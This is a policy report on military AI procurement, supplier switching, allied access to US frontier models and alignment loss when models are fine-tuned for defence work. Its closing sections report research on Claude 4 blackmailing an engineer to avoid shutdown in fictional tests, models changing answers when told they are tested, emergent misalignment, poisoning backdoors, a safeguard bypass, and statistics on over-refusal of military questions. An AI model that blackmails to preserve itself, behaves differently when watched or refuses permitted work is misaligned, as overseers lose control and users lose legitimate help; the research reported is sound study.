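Fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new supplier's model, because it changes only the old model's weights. The team can train the new model on the same examples if it kept them and has the right to give them to another company. It can also reuse its test questions, but it has to run them again and write some new ones. For example, if staff wrote the old questions because the old model confused two ports with similar names, those questions may not reveal the new model's mistakes.

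Security officials then have to approve the replacement for use on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Reviews for unclassified systems can also overrun. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the GenAI.mil portal in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*) describes as months of security testing.

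Staff habits may take longest to change. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on machines), thinks the risk rises slightly early in a switch. People will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The power users who built the most customised workflows have the most to relearn.

The next switch could be harder. Kahn said in March that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, and that Claude ran on top of existing software and could not trigger weapons or other physical effects. Replacing an agent that can search databases, send messages and schedule flights would require staff to rebuild and test far more connections and permissions. Because the War Department is enthusiastic about agents, it has more reason to plan for replacing them.

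### Contract terms that make switching easier

A buyer can reduce this work by acting while suppliers are still competing for the contract. CSIS's brief on British defence procurement recommends standard clauses for AI contracts above a certain size. The clauses mainly deal with four problems.

| Contract term | What the buyer gets | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Control of its training examples, test data and settings, so that it can give them to a new supplier | Staff must still adapt and retest them |
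| Portability | Export tools, documentation and a common software interface | Models with the same interface can give different answers |
| Continuity of service | A copy of the weights with a neutral third party, a right to take over the service, or a successor named in advance | A stored copy becomes outdated and needs chips and skilled staff to run |
| Notice of withdrawal | A warning before the supplier ends the service or changes it substantially | The notice is too short if switching takes longer |

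Data rights and portability probably give a buyer the most protection for the money, because they cost a supplier little and help whatever the reason for the switch. A buyer that keeps its prompts and test questions can also try out a rival model before it needs one.

Storing the weights with a third party is harder to negotiate. British policy already calls for access to the weights and training data, but CSIS points out that this access depends on the supplier's cooperation and gives no protection if the supplier fails or refuses. A frontier developer has good reason to resist because the weights are its most valuable asset. The ministry may be able to get a small British company that needs the contract to agree, but it has much less leverage over OpenAI or Google.

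The notice period should be at least as long as it takes to switch suppliers. If replacing a model takes seven months, 30 days' notice leaves the buyer with no service, or a hurried substitute, for six months. The buyer can shorten that gap by keeping an approved replacement on the same network. It will then need less notice, and suppliers will accept a shorter notice period more easily.

CSIS also wants suppliers to disclose the models, components and countries that their systems depend on, at the start of a contract and after any significant change. Such a list would have shortened the Air Force contractors' search for Claude. Another proposal would save time on testing: a model retrained on fresh data for the same job could go through a shorter approval process than one with a new design or use.

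None of these clauses would have kept Claude in service, because the government decided to remove it. But data rights and portability might have made the removal cheaper.

### The June 2026 memorandum

In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump blamed previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" (quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution*, 2026). Claude became the first frontier model on classified networks in late 2024, under President Biden, but the Trump administration added no rival frontier model there for another year. According to MeriTalk, the memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to update their procurement processes so they can quickly bring in models from several suppliers.

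Trump also barred companies from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports. This rule addresses sudden withdrawal but could slow urgent repairs. For example, if OpenAI discovered a way to trick its classified model into leaking data, it should not have to wait for approval before fixing the flaw. Contracts could avoid this problem by approving certain emergency repairs in advance.

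The memorandum will change little until officials write it into contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that it seemed to be more about dependency on single suppliers than about the Anthropic lawsuits. She said the government clearly wants to be able to drop contractors more easily, and she is "waiting to see what that looks like in a clause." The power to drop a supplier quickly is useful only if another can take over; otherwise, it makes the buyer more likely to cause its own shortage.

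### How much protection extra suppliers give

In an invented example, a ministry has three suppliers, each with a 10% chance of being lost in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Adding a 5% chance of a common-cause failure that removes all three raises that chance to about 5.1%. The ministry keeps at least one supplier only if that event doesn't happen and the three don't all fail independently, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.999, or about 94.9%.

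| Number of suppliers | Chance of losing all of them if failures are independent | The same chance with a 5% risk of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second supplier. Adding a fourth reduces the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas halving the risk of the shared failure would cut the total risk with three suppliers to about 2.6%. A ministry with two or three suppliers should therefore focus less on finding another and more on what its existing suppliers have in common.

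Extra suppliers also mean more frequent disruption. Even without the shared event, a ministry with three suppliers has a 27% chance of losing at least one in a year, compared with 10% if it has one. Each loss should do less damage because other models keep running, but someone still has to move the work to them.

The calculation assumes that the remaining suppliers can take over immediately. The Pentagon's other three developers could not have done so in February 2026, because their models weren't on classified networks. A second supplier counts as a backup only after its model has passed the security review and staff have tried it on the work it would take over.

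### What the suppliers share

The suppliers rely on somewhat different cloud companies and chips, so a fault confined to one cloud company would not stop all of them. In February, Defense One reported that Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon's cloud and trained its models on Amazon's chips, while Google used its own cloud and chips. xAI worked with Oracle and did most of its training on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft, though it had recently announced a partnership with Amazon.

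But models from different developers can still end up in the same data centre, because on classified networks they have to run in the few that the government has approved for secret information. Two models in one building share a power supply and network connections, even if their developers trained them on different clouds. Maven is also a common point of failure, because its users get both ChatGPT and Grok through Palantir's software. It has replaced several older systems, so staff might have nothing to go back to if it failed.

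The developers also share a chip manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes advanced chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Chips already in American data centres would keep working during a war over Taiwan, but new ones could become scarce just as the Pentagon needed more computing. The effects would build up over months, unlike those of a power failure, which a backup generator can cover for a few days.

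Similar training data also links suppliers, though less visibly. The same poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in several developers' models. If someone discovered the backdoor during a war, the Pentagon might have to withdraw all the affected models at once. Different developers' models can also make the same errors, which further weakens the protection of having several suppliers.

Politics may be the most important dependency that suppliers share, and adding suppliers or using different data centres does little to reduce it. An argument over the standard any-lawful-use clause could involve every supplier. For example, if journalists revealed that an agency was using several companies' models to track protesters, employees at all of those companies might press for withdrawal in the same week. A court ruling or a new statute could also restrict the same use of every model.

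### Suppliers that withdraw or pause

Microsoft has already withdrawn services from a military customer. In August 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that it had reviewed its own business records without looking at the customer's data.

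A government that rents computing can keep a supplier from reading its data, but the supplier may still learn roughly what the government is doing from accounts and internal emails. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article. Stored recordings are relatively easy to move, but a workflow that depended on one company's model would have taken longer, for the reasons that made Claude hard to replace.

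The withdrawal can also be defended. If the unit was breaking Microsoft's terms, the company was enforcing a contract its customer had accepted, and the people whose calls the unit recorded had no other way to make it stop. A government that wants protection from such decisions asks its suppliers to give up a power that sometimes prevents abuse. This demand is easier to justify if courts or legislators can prevent the abuse instead.

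In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company did not withdraw existing models, so customers lost improvements rather than a service. The pause probably did not affect most Pentagon users, since the department had already excluded Anthropic. If one of the department's current suppliers paused releases, Hegseth's 30-day target would not help, because the 30 days start when a model becomes public.

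A developer that pauses general release of a new model could still give it to selected agencies, as Anthropic seems to have done with Mythos at the NSA. But an agency should ask why the company is holding the model back. Weak filters against public misuse may matter little on a closed network with vetted users, but a fault in the model's own behaviour would still be serious. If several developers found the same fault at once, they might all pause together, which would be another common-cause failure.

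### Several suppliers or a model the government controls

So far, the Pentagon has responded by using several suppliers. An official told Vincent in August that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Having several suppliers also keeps prices down through competition and lets staff pick the best model for each job. But each additional model has to pass its own tests. If a department has 20 uses for AI and each developer releases four new versions a year, testing one developer's models on every use takes 80 rounds of tests a year, and testing three developers' models takes 240. Testers with three times the work may do each test less well, especially under pressure to deploy within 30 days.

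The department could test one main model on all 20 uses and a backup only on the five that can't stop, such as warning of missile attacks or planning medical evacuations. That would take 100 rounds of tests a year, instead of the 240 needed to test three models on every use. If the main model became unavailable, staff would go back to ordinary software and manual work for the other 15 uses for a while, as they did for some in March.

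A government could instead own a model outright. No company could then withdraw it, and the government would decide when to change it. But few ministries could match what private developers spend, so a ministry that trained its own general model would probably end up with a worse one. It would still need the same chips, electricity and scarce engineers. Ownership makes more sense for narrow jobs, such as translating a particular dialect or recognising the sound of a submarine, where the ministry's private data is more useful than a large model's general knowledge.

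Downloadable weights are a cheaper way for the government to control a model. No supplier can take the model away, but the government has to handle security repairs and updates itself. In June, the White House told national security agencies to adapt "the best commercial and open-source technologies" (*Fact Sheet*, 2026), but Washington's distrust of Chinese models narrows the choice for a classified network.

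A downloadable model kept in reserve can be weaker than the best commercial one, as long as it can summarise reports or translate messages well enough until the main service returns. A government could combine two approved commercial models, preferably in separate data centres, with a downloadable one for the few tasks that must continue. This would protect against most technical failures and against a dispute that affected every company, but not against a loss of power or a hidden flaw that all three models shared.

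Whatever combination a command chooses, the easiest way to find out whether it works is to rehearse. The command could turn off its main model for a day, move urgent tasks to the backup and record what fails. It might find that a prompt no longer works, that a database rejects the new model's requests or that nobody remembers how to do a job by hand. The Pentagon discovered these problems during a war with Iran, after it had already ordered Claude's removal.

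## How allied governments secure access to foreign models

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it could turn to other American developers. An ally that loses access to American models may not have that option, because the US government has authority over all the leading suppliers.

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, including Americans. The ban extended to cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The British government spent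 the weekend lobbying for an exemption, and Washington reportedly replied that there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

The US government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down, later found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, allies lost access to their best American models because of a capability that was also available to them in a Chinese model.

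American customers got Mythos 5 back first. The government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still in talks with officials about when its foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

### How another state's law reaches an ally

The June order was an export control, a rule that makes a company get a licence before it supplies certain goods or technology to foreigners. The US Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic made security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), but the department can withdraw access again when it sees fit (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). The control depended on the user's nationality, so running the models in a British data centre would not have given a British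 analyst access.

Washington can also pressure a supplier without a formal order. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A US official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Such a request is harder to contest than an export control because there may be no published decision to challenge.

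A third danger is that American customers will come first in a crisis. The president could use the Defense Production Act to put American defence orders for computing ahead of an ally's. The United States has security of supply arrangements with Britain, Australia and other allies, which let them ask the Pentagon to give their defence orders priority at American companies. But the arrangements are not binding, and the Pentagon would be considering an ally's request when its own forces needed the same computers. Even without a government order, companies may favour American customers because the US market is larger.

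### Four strategies

An allied government can respond in four main ways, and most combine several of them.

| Strategy | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic frontier developer | A supplier under the government's own law | Enormous investment, probably for a weaker model that still needs imported chips |
| Domestic adaptation of downloadable weights | A copy that no foreign government can switch off | The ally must test and repair a model that is usually behind the best, and new versions may stop coming |
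| Negotiated access to foreign models | The best models in normal times | Concessions to a foreign government that can still stop access |
| Pooling with allies | Shared costs and more bargaining power | Slower decisions, and exposure to each partner's laws and politics |

A government that adapts downloadable weights still depends on foreign developers for the next version. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, warns that developers may stop giving away their most powerful models as competition between states grows, or that governments may stop them. An ally's existing copies would then fall behind. Downloadable weights are therefore better suited to tasks whose difficulty changes slowly, such as translating manuals, than to cyber defence, where attackers' tools keep improving.

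### Britain's money and its buying rules

In a speech on 28 April 2026, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, warned that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from 60% a year earlier (ITPro's *Liz Kendall*). She promised a plan for British AI hardware but did not propose self-sufficiency. She said that for Britain, AI sovereignty means "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" (quoted by PoliticsHome).

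The main source of money is the Sovereign AI Unit, which has £500 million to invest in British companies. The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026) gives this amount as $675 million and lists grants of $1.3 million to $12 million for datasets and automated laboratories. Merchant cites an estimate of about $500 billion for developing frontier models, more than 700 times the size of the fund. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the fund is far too small to pay for a British rival to OpenAI.

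The fund also offers each company up to 1 million GPU hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips, so the largest award equals a little over a week's use of the whole machine. Meta used about 31 million GPU hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. A British company could use its award to adapt an existing model or train a narrow one, but not to train a model of that size from scratch.

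Demand for compute is much larger than supply. In three months, the fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That much computing would occupy Isambard-AI for about 17 months.

The government also wants to use its purchases to support British suppliers. CSIS writes that the government directed departments in March 2026 to prioritise them. The UK government's *British shipbuilding, steel, AI and energy infrastructure to be prioritised* is worded more weakly, favouring British business only "where necessary to protect our national security".

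The UK government's June guidance, *Protecting the UK’s national security through public procurement* (2026), is weaker still. Departments should consult the technology department about AI purchases worth £5 million or more if they involve hardware, critical national infrastructure or sensitive information. They can then set aside some competition rules if national security justifies it, but they must decide case by case and respect trade agreements. A defence ministry planning an £8 million system to sort soldiers' medical records would have to ask for advice, but could still buy an American model.

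The same guidance acknowledges that without enough control over computing infrastructure, Britain "cannot guarantee the continuity of access required for national security". The rules help by pushing departments to consider that risk before they sign a contract, but they can't create a British supplier where none exists.

### France and Germany

Paris-based Mistral is the closest Europe has to a frontier developer. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all its services access to Mistral's models, running on French infrastructure. The US government could not order Mistral to cut off the French army in the way it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. The US would have more influence over Mistral's hardware, since Mistral uses chips from Nvidia, which also owns a stake in Mistral.

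Merchant is sceptical of this strategy, arguing that Mistral and its Canadian counterpart, Cohere, are falling further behind the frontier and turning to services for businesses. That is a good reason for Australia not to copy the strategy, but a weaker reason for France to stop using Mistral, because France already has the company and an army can get a lot of use out of a model that is some way behind the best.

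Helsing, Germany's best-known defence AI company, builds AI for specific military tasks. In 2023, the German government chose Helsing and the Swedish company Saab to provide AI for electronic warfare on the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft. In February 2026, the German parliament's budget committee approved a first order of strike drones from Helsing. A European company can compete on narrow systems like these without matching OpenAI's spending, but these systems can't do staff work such as summarising 300 pages of logistics reports.

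Helsing and Mistral announced a partnership in February 2025 to develop defence models that combine vision, language and action. The partnership could eventually connect general and narrow AI systems, but the announcement is not evidence that European forces can already replace their American models.

### Australia's case for managed dependence

Merchant's report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney concludes that Australia can't end its dependence on the United States by building its own models. Proposed government-owned "AI factories" would cost A$4.5 billion to A$5 billion over five years and, in Merchant's view, produce models well behind the frontier. The report recommends "managed dependence", which means accepting that the models will be American and bargaining for better terms.

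Australia already depends heavily on American cloud companies. Its GovAI platform for government agencies runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Amazon will also operate the country's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud, due in 2027, and there is no alternative platform at that level of classification. Even if the data stays in Australia, American companies will control the chips and cloud services.

Merchant wants Australia to secure two things: models as capable as those Americans can use at home, and enough computing in Australia for sensitive work. That would take agreements with three groups:

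- The US government would exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models.
- American developers would promise prompt releases and availability on classified networks, without unreasonable limits on use.
- Cloud companies would commit to capacity, continuity and prices in return for good conditions for their data centres.

Australia needs something to offer in return for access to foreign models. Merchant looks for assets that the AI industry can't easily do without, replace or buy elsewhere. One is gallium, a metal used to make semiconductors. China produces 98% of it and banned exports to the United States in December 2024. Merchant thinks Australia could become one of the main sources outside China if it adds a second refinery at Pinjarra, in Western Australia.

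A more ambitious idea is to host the data centres where American companies train new models. In Virginia, a new data centre can wait four to seven years for a grid connection, while Australia has plenty of land and sunshine. It has also hosted secret American facilities for decades, most famously at Pine Gap. A developer that had installed billions of dollars' worth of chips in Australia would find it expensive to leave.

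The third asset is testing. Australia's AI Safety Institute gets A$7.5 million a year, compared with about A$132 million for Britain's, so Merchant wants the Australian institute to specialise in national security. It could use the skills of the country's signals intelligence agency to test whether models help with cyberattacks.

Merchant rules out threatening to withhold any of these assets, because Australia's value to the United States rests on trust. Merchant argues that withdrawing access from such a useful partner would be very damaging politically. This argument has some merit, since the promise of critical minerals seems to have helped Australia get technology talks with Washington in October 2025.

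However, Britain's experience is a hard test of the theory. Britain hosts a leading testing institute, has agreements with three American-owned developers and shares intelligence with the United States, yet it could not get an exemption in June, and its testers lost access to new models in September. Merchant also points out that the United States suspended its technology deal with Britain during an unrelated trade dispute.

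The quick reversal in October suggests that good relations can shorten an interruption even if they can't prevent one. Political costs may also be better at deterring deliberate pressure on an ally than a rushed security decision. The June order went ahead even though it would also cut off American users. Australia faces a timing problem too, because Washington can change its access rules in a day, while a refinery or a training centre takes years to build.

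### Pooling with allies

Pillar 2 is the advanced technology branch of AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) calls it a "generational opportunity" and recommends joint centres of excellence. Pillar 2 could help the three countries' systems work together and give British and Australian companies a larger market. But it offers little protection against a US export control, because the United States is one of the partners.

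Wider groups have the same difficulty. At the G7 summit in France in June, leaders discussed broader access for trusted allies, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. Three months later, the White House still asked developers to keep new models from British testers. In late June, while the restrictions on Mythos and Fable were still in force, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains. This gave the United States some of what it wanted, but the Europeans got no public guarantee of access to models.

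Allies could also pool resources without the United States. If four governments each contributed as much as Britain's £500 million, they would have £2 billion, still too little to build a frontier model. The same money would go much further on adapting downloadable models for military use. One country could maintain a model for translating Ukrainian and Russian and another a model for sorting satellite images, and each could keep a copy of both.

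The partners would have to agree on security rules, data sharing and who may use the models in a war. A country that refused to let its model support another's operation would recreate the problem the pool was meant to solve. But Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, warns that separate national AI programmes could produce incompatible systems, leaving allied forces less able to work together.

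### How secure a domestic model would be

Anger at the June ban strengthened the case for domestic models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying on a few American providers (Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026)). Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* compares the ban to the US handling of the Snowden leaks, which exposed American surveillance of allies, because both treated allies as adversaries. The argument for having a domestic supplier is sound, since access to a foreign one can end for reasons unrelated to the customer, but it is less clear how much security a domestic supplier provides.

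Companies can fail or change owners. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, told the Defence Committee that fewer than one in five British AI start-ups survive for four years. Successful ones attract foreign buyers. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. Butcher reports that British testers regained access to unreleased models in October, including DeepMind's. A ministry that wants a supplier to remain under national control may need the power to block its sale, or a stake in the company.

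A domestic model may also be weaker, and how much that matters depends on the task. Merchant argues that a model behind the frontier is no substitute when rivals have better ones. This is convincing for cyber defence, since an attacker with a better model may find a flaw that the defender's model misses. It is much less convincing for translation or stock control, where a slightly better model than the enemy's brings little advantage. Anthropic found that older models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which suggests that the gap between models can be small even in some cyber work.

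Fewer people look for faults in a model that has fewer users. Hundreds of researchers may try to break a popular American model in its first week, while a model built for one ministry may be tested only by that ministry. A short list of known faults is therefore weak evidence that a domestic model is safe. A small developer that gets most of its income from one ministry may also be reluctant to tell that ministry what its model can't do, or to refuse a dangerous use.

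A modest national data centre for essential defence work is a better investment than Merchant suggests. Merchant argues that a government that builds its own data centres merely exchanges dependence on an American cloud company for dependence on an American chip designer. But a cloud company can stop a service in minutes, whereas chips that a ministry already owns will keep running for years after a ban on new ones, which gives the government time to negotiate.

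Ownership of the cloud matters more in a sudden dispute. PoliticsHome reports that Amazon Web Services and Palantir have given assurances that their British operations are separate from their American ones, but also that there is doubt about whether the companies could defy the US government. Britain could put such promises in a contract, but a company that had to choose between breaking a British contract and breaking American law would probably break the contract.

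### Contract terms and guarantees

Under JSP 936, Britain's military AI policy, officials are to assess foreign export controls so that the Ministry of Defence keeps the "necessary Freedom of Action to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI". To operate a model during a dispute, the ministry needs a copy on machines it controls. Maintaining the model takes documentation and skilled staff, and modifying it takes the weights and permission to fine-tune them. Upgrades are the hardest to secure, because only the developer can supply the next version and a foreign government can forbid it to do so.

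The contract clauses CSIS proposes would help governments operate, maintain and modify a model, if suppliers accepted them. Officials would also know whose laws apply if suppliers had to disclose where their computing takes place.

Britain has looser agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each commits the developer to deploying AI within the British government, but Merchant judges that they only partly deal with access on secure government systems. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) instead criticises Britain's partnerships with technology companies for providing access without building British skills. Australia's agreement with Anthropic covers safety research and economic data, but is weaker on government use.

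No ally has publicly obtained guaranteed access to American frontier models. The nearest precedent is AUKUS, which lets Britain and Australia buy many American defence goods without a licence. Merchant suggests extending that arrangement to AI models. The existing exemption did not protect Britain from the June order, which came from the Commerce Department rather than the State Department, which runs the main arms export licensing system.

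Using more than one American developer can help an ally when an order applies to a single company. The European Union had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos, according to EU spokesman Thomas Regnier. Using several developers would not protect an ally against a rule covering every American frontier model. For essential work, an ally could negotiate for a copy of a model on its own classified network, with an agreed schedule of updates. If Washington stopped the updates, the ally would still have an ageing model and some months to find another.

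## How alignment weakens when a model is adapted for military work

A government with its own copy of a model can fine-tune it to refuse lawful military work less often. The same training can weaken the model's good behaviour in ways that a test of its military skills would miss.

### How a model learns to behave well

A new model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing, some of it cruel or dishonest. Developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. They give it examples of good answers to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and developers score them, then adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people, from a second model that predicts people's judgements or from automatic checks.

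Developers can score a model's behaviour in only a sample of situations, and the model has to generalise from them. Suppose they reward a model for refusing to explain how to build a bomb. The model could learn to refuse people who plan to hurt someone, or it could learn to refuse any question about explosives. Both rules give the same results in training, so developers can't tell from the scores which one the model has learned. But a model that learned to refuse any question about explosives would also refuse an army engineer who asks how to clear a mined road. Its alignment is brittle, because it behaves as intended only while new situations resemble its training.

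Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. One scenario gave the model the goal of serving American interests, and the model reasoned that it had to prevent its own shutdown to keep serving them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered whether Anthropic's rewards had encouraged this by mistake, but concluded that the safety training had mainly been too narrow. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act. In that unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have fallen back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, which included science fiction about dangerous AIs. It behaved even worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

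Even one added sentence can change a model's judgements about war. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) compared the answers of 20 models with and without a sentence telling them that this was an alignment test. For nine of the models, adding the sentence changed the most important factor from the chance of success to the number of civilian victims. A ministry that sees only the answers given under test could therefore misjudge how the model will weigh civilian deaths in use.

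### How often models refuse military questions

The best public measurement of how often models refuse military questions comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells military models. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), the company tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written without AI assistance. The main question writer had served in the Special Forces for 20 years. The company asked for realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe. It also had AI models write 1,500 variations on the questions.

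| Model | Share of the veterans' questions answered | Share of the AI-written variations answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 65.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT 5 Nano | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 22.1% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 85.9% |
| EdgeRunner 20B with refusals removed (military) | 69.5% | 82.0% |

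The public models' answer rates ranged from 1.5% to 66.7%. The public model with the highest rate, DeepSeek R1, is Chinese, so the Pentagon is unlikely to choose it for a classified network. A version of Grok 4.1 answered 58.1% of the questions with its reasoning mode off and 16.6% with it on. Some models also changed the subject or gave a vague reply instead of openly refusing. MiniMax M2 did this 21.3% of the time.

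These rates do not show how often a model would refuse ordinary military work, because the veterans chose questions that were likely to be refused. A model that refuses 95% of these questions may still draft every supply request it receives. The company tested the models through public services, so the results may not apply to versions such as Claude Gov. It also has a commercial interest in showing that civilian models are unsuitable, and it keeps the veterans' questions private. Still, a spread from 1.5% to 66.7% on the same questions is too wide for the choice of questions to explain, and it helps explain why Pentagon officials asked for models that seldom refuse.

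The scores also don't measure whether the answers are correct. The researchers searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and had another model classify the replies that contained one. A confident answer with the wrong dose of a battlefield drug would count as a success.

Training a model on military material did not make it more willing to answer, which may be the most useful result for a ministry. EdgeRunner 20B is a military version of gpt-oss-20b, a model with downloadable weights from OpenAI, and both answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions. When its developer removed refusals from EdgeRunner 20B, the answer rate rose by 66.5 percentage points, while performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%.

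### Emergent misalignment

The model's behaviour may have changed in other ways despite that small average loss. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. None of this was in the training examples. A comparison model fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way.

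The headline figure of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads. Some think a model learns many kinds of character from the text it is first trained on. In their view, further training on examples of handing over sabotaged code without a warning makes a malicious character more likely, which affects answers on every subject. Others think the cause lies in the training process itself. If character matters most, a ministry should worry about what its examples imply about the assistant's motives, but if the process does, it should worry about how long and how intensively it trains the model.

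### How common the effect is

Later experiments confirmed the effect but showed that it depends heavily on the model and the training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned separately for medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts about other subjects, 27% to 35% of their answers were misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with downloadable weights, and judged more than a million answers. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the 12 others, only two did so in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models tended to become more misaligned, which should concern defence departments because they want the most capable models.

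Schreiber and Goldstein also found that most models learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, and it became misaligned only afterwards. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training early prevented it and kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't let customers stop and choose an earlier version, so on GPT-4o the researchers made each adjustment to the weights much smaller, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

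Early stopping worked much less well when the training data was closer to the behaviour being measured. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned on questions about harm and deception. In no case could early stopping prevent this and still keep 90% of the skill being trained.

A larger comparison published in November 2026 complicates the link with size. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They excluded test questions on the training topic, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as misaligned just for giving more of it. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship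 to size.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The largest model in the November study had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects from insecure code. Insecure code also had little effect in that study when the researchers used Betley's original eight questions, and most of the misalignment came from other datasets.

The two newest models in that comparison were the least affected. But the fine-tuning technique changed only part of Qwen3.8-27B, so its score of almost zero may reflect the technique rather than greater resistance in the model. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset, and another run could give a different result.

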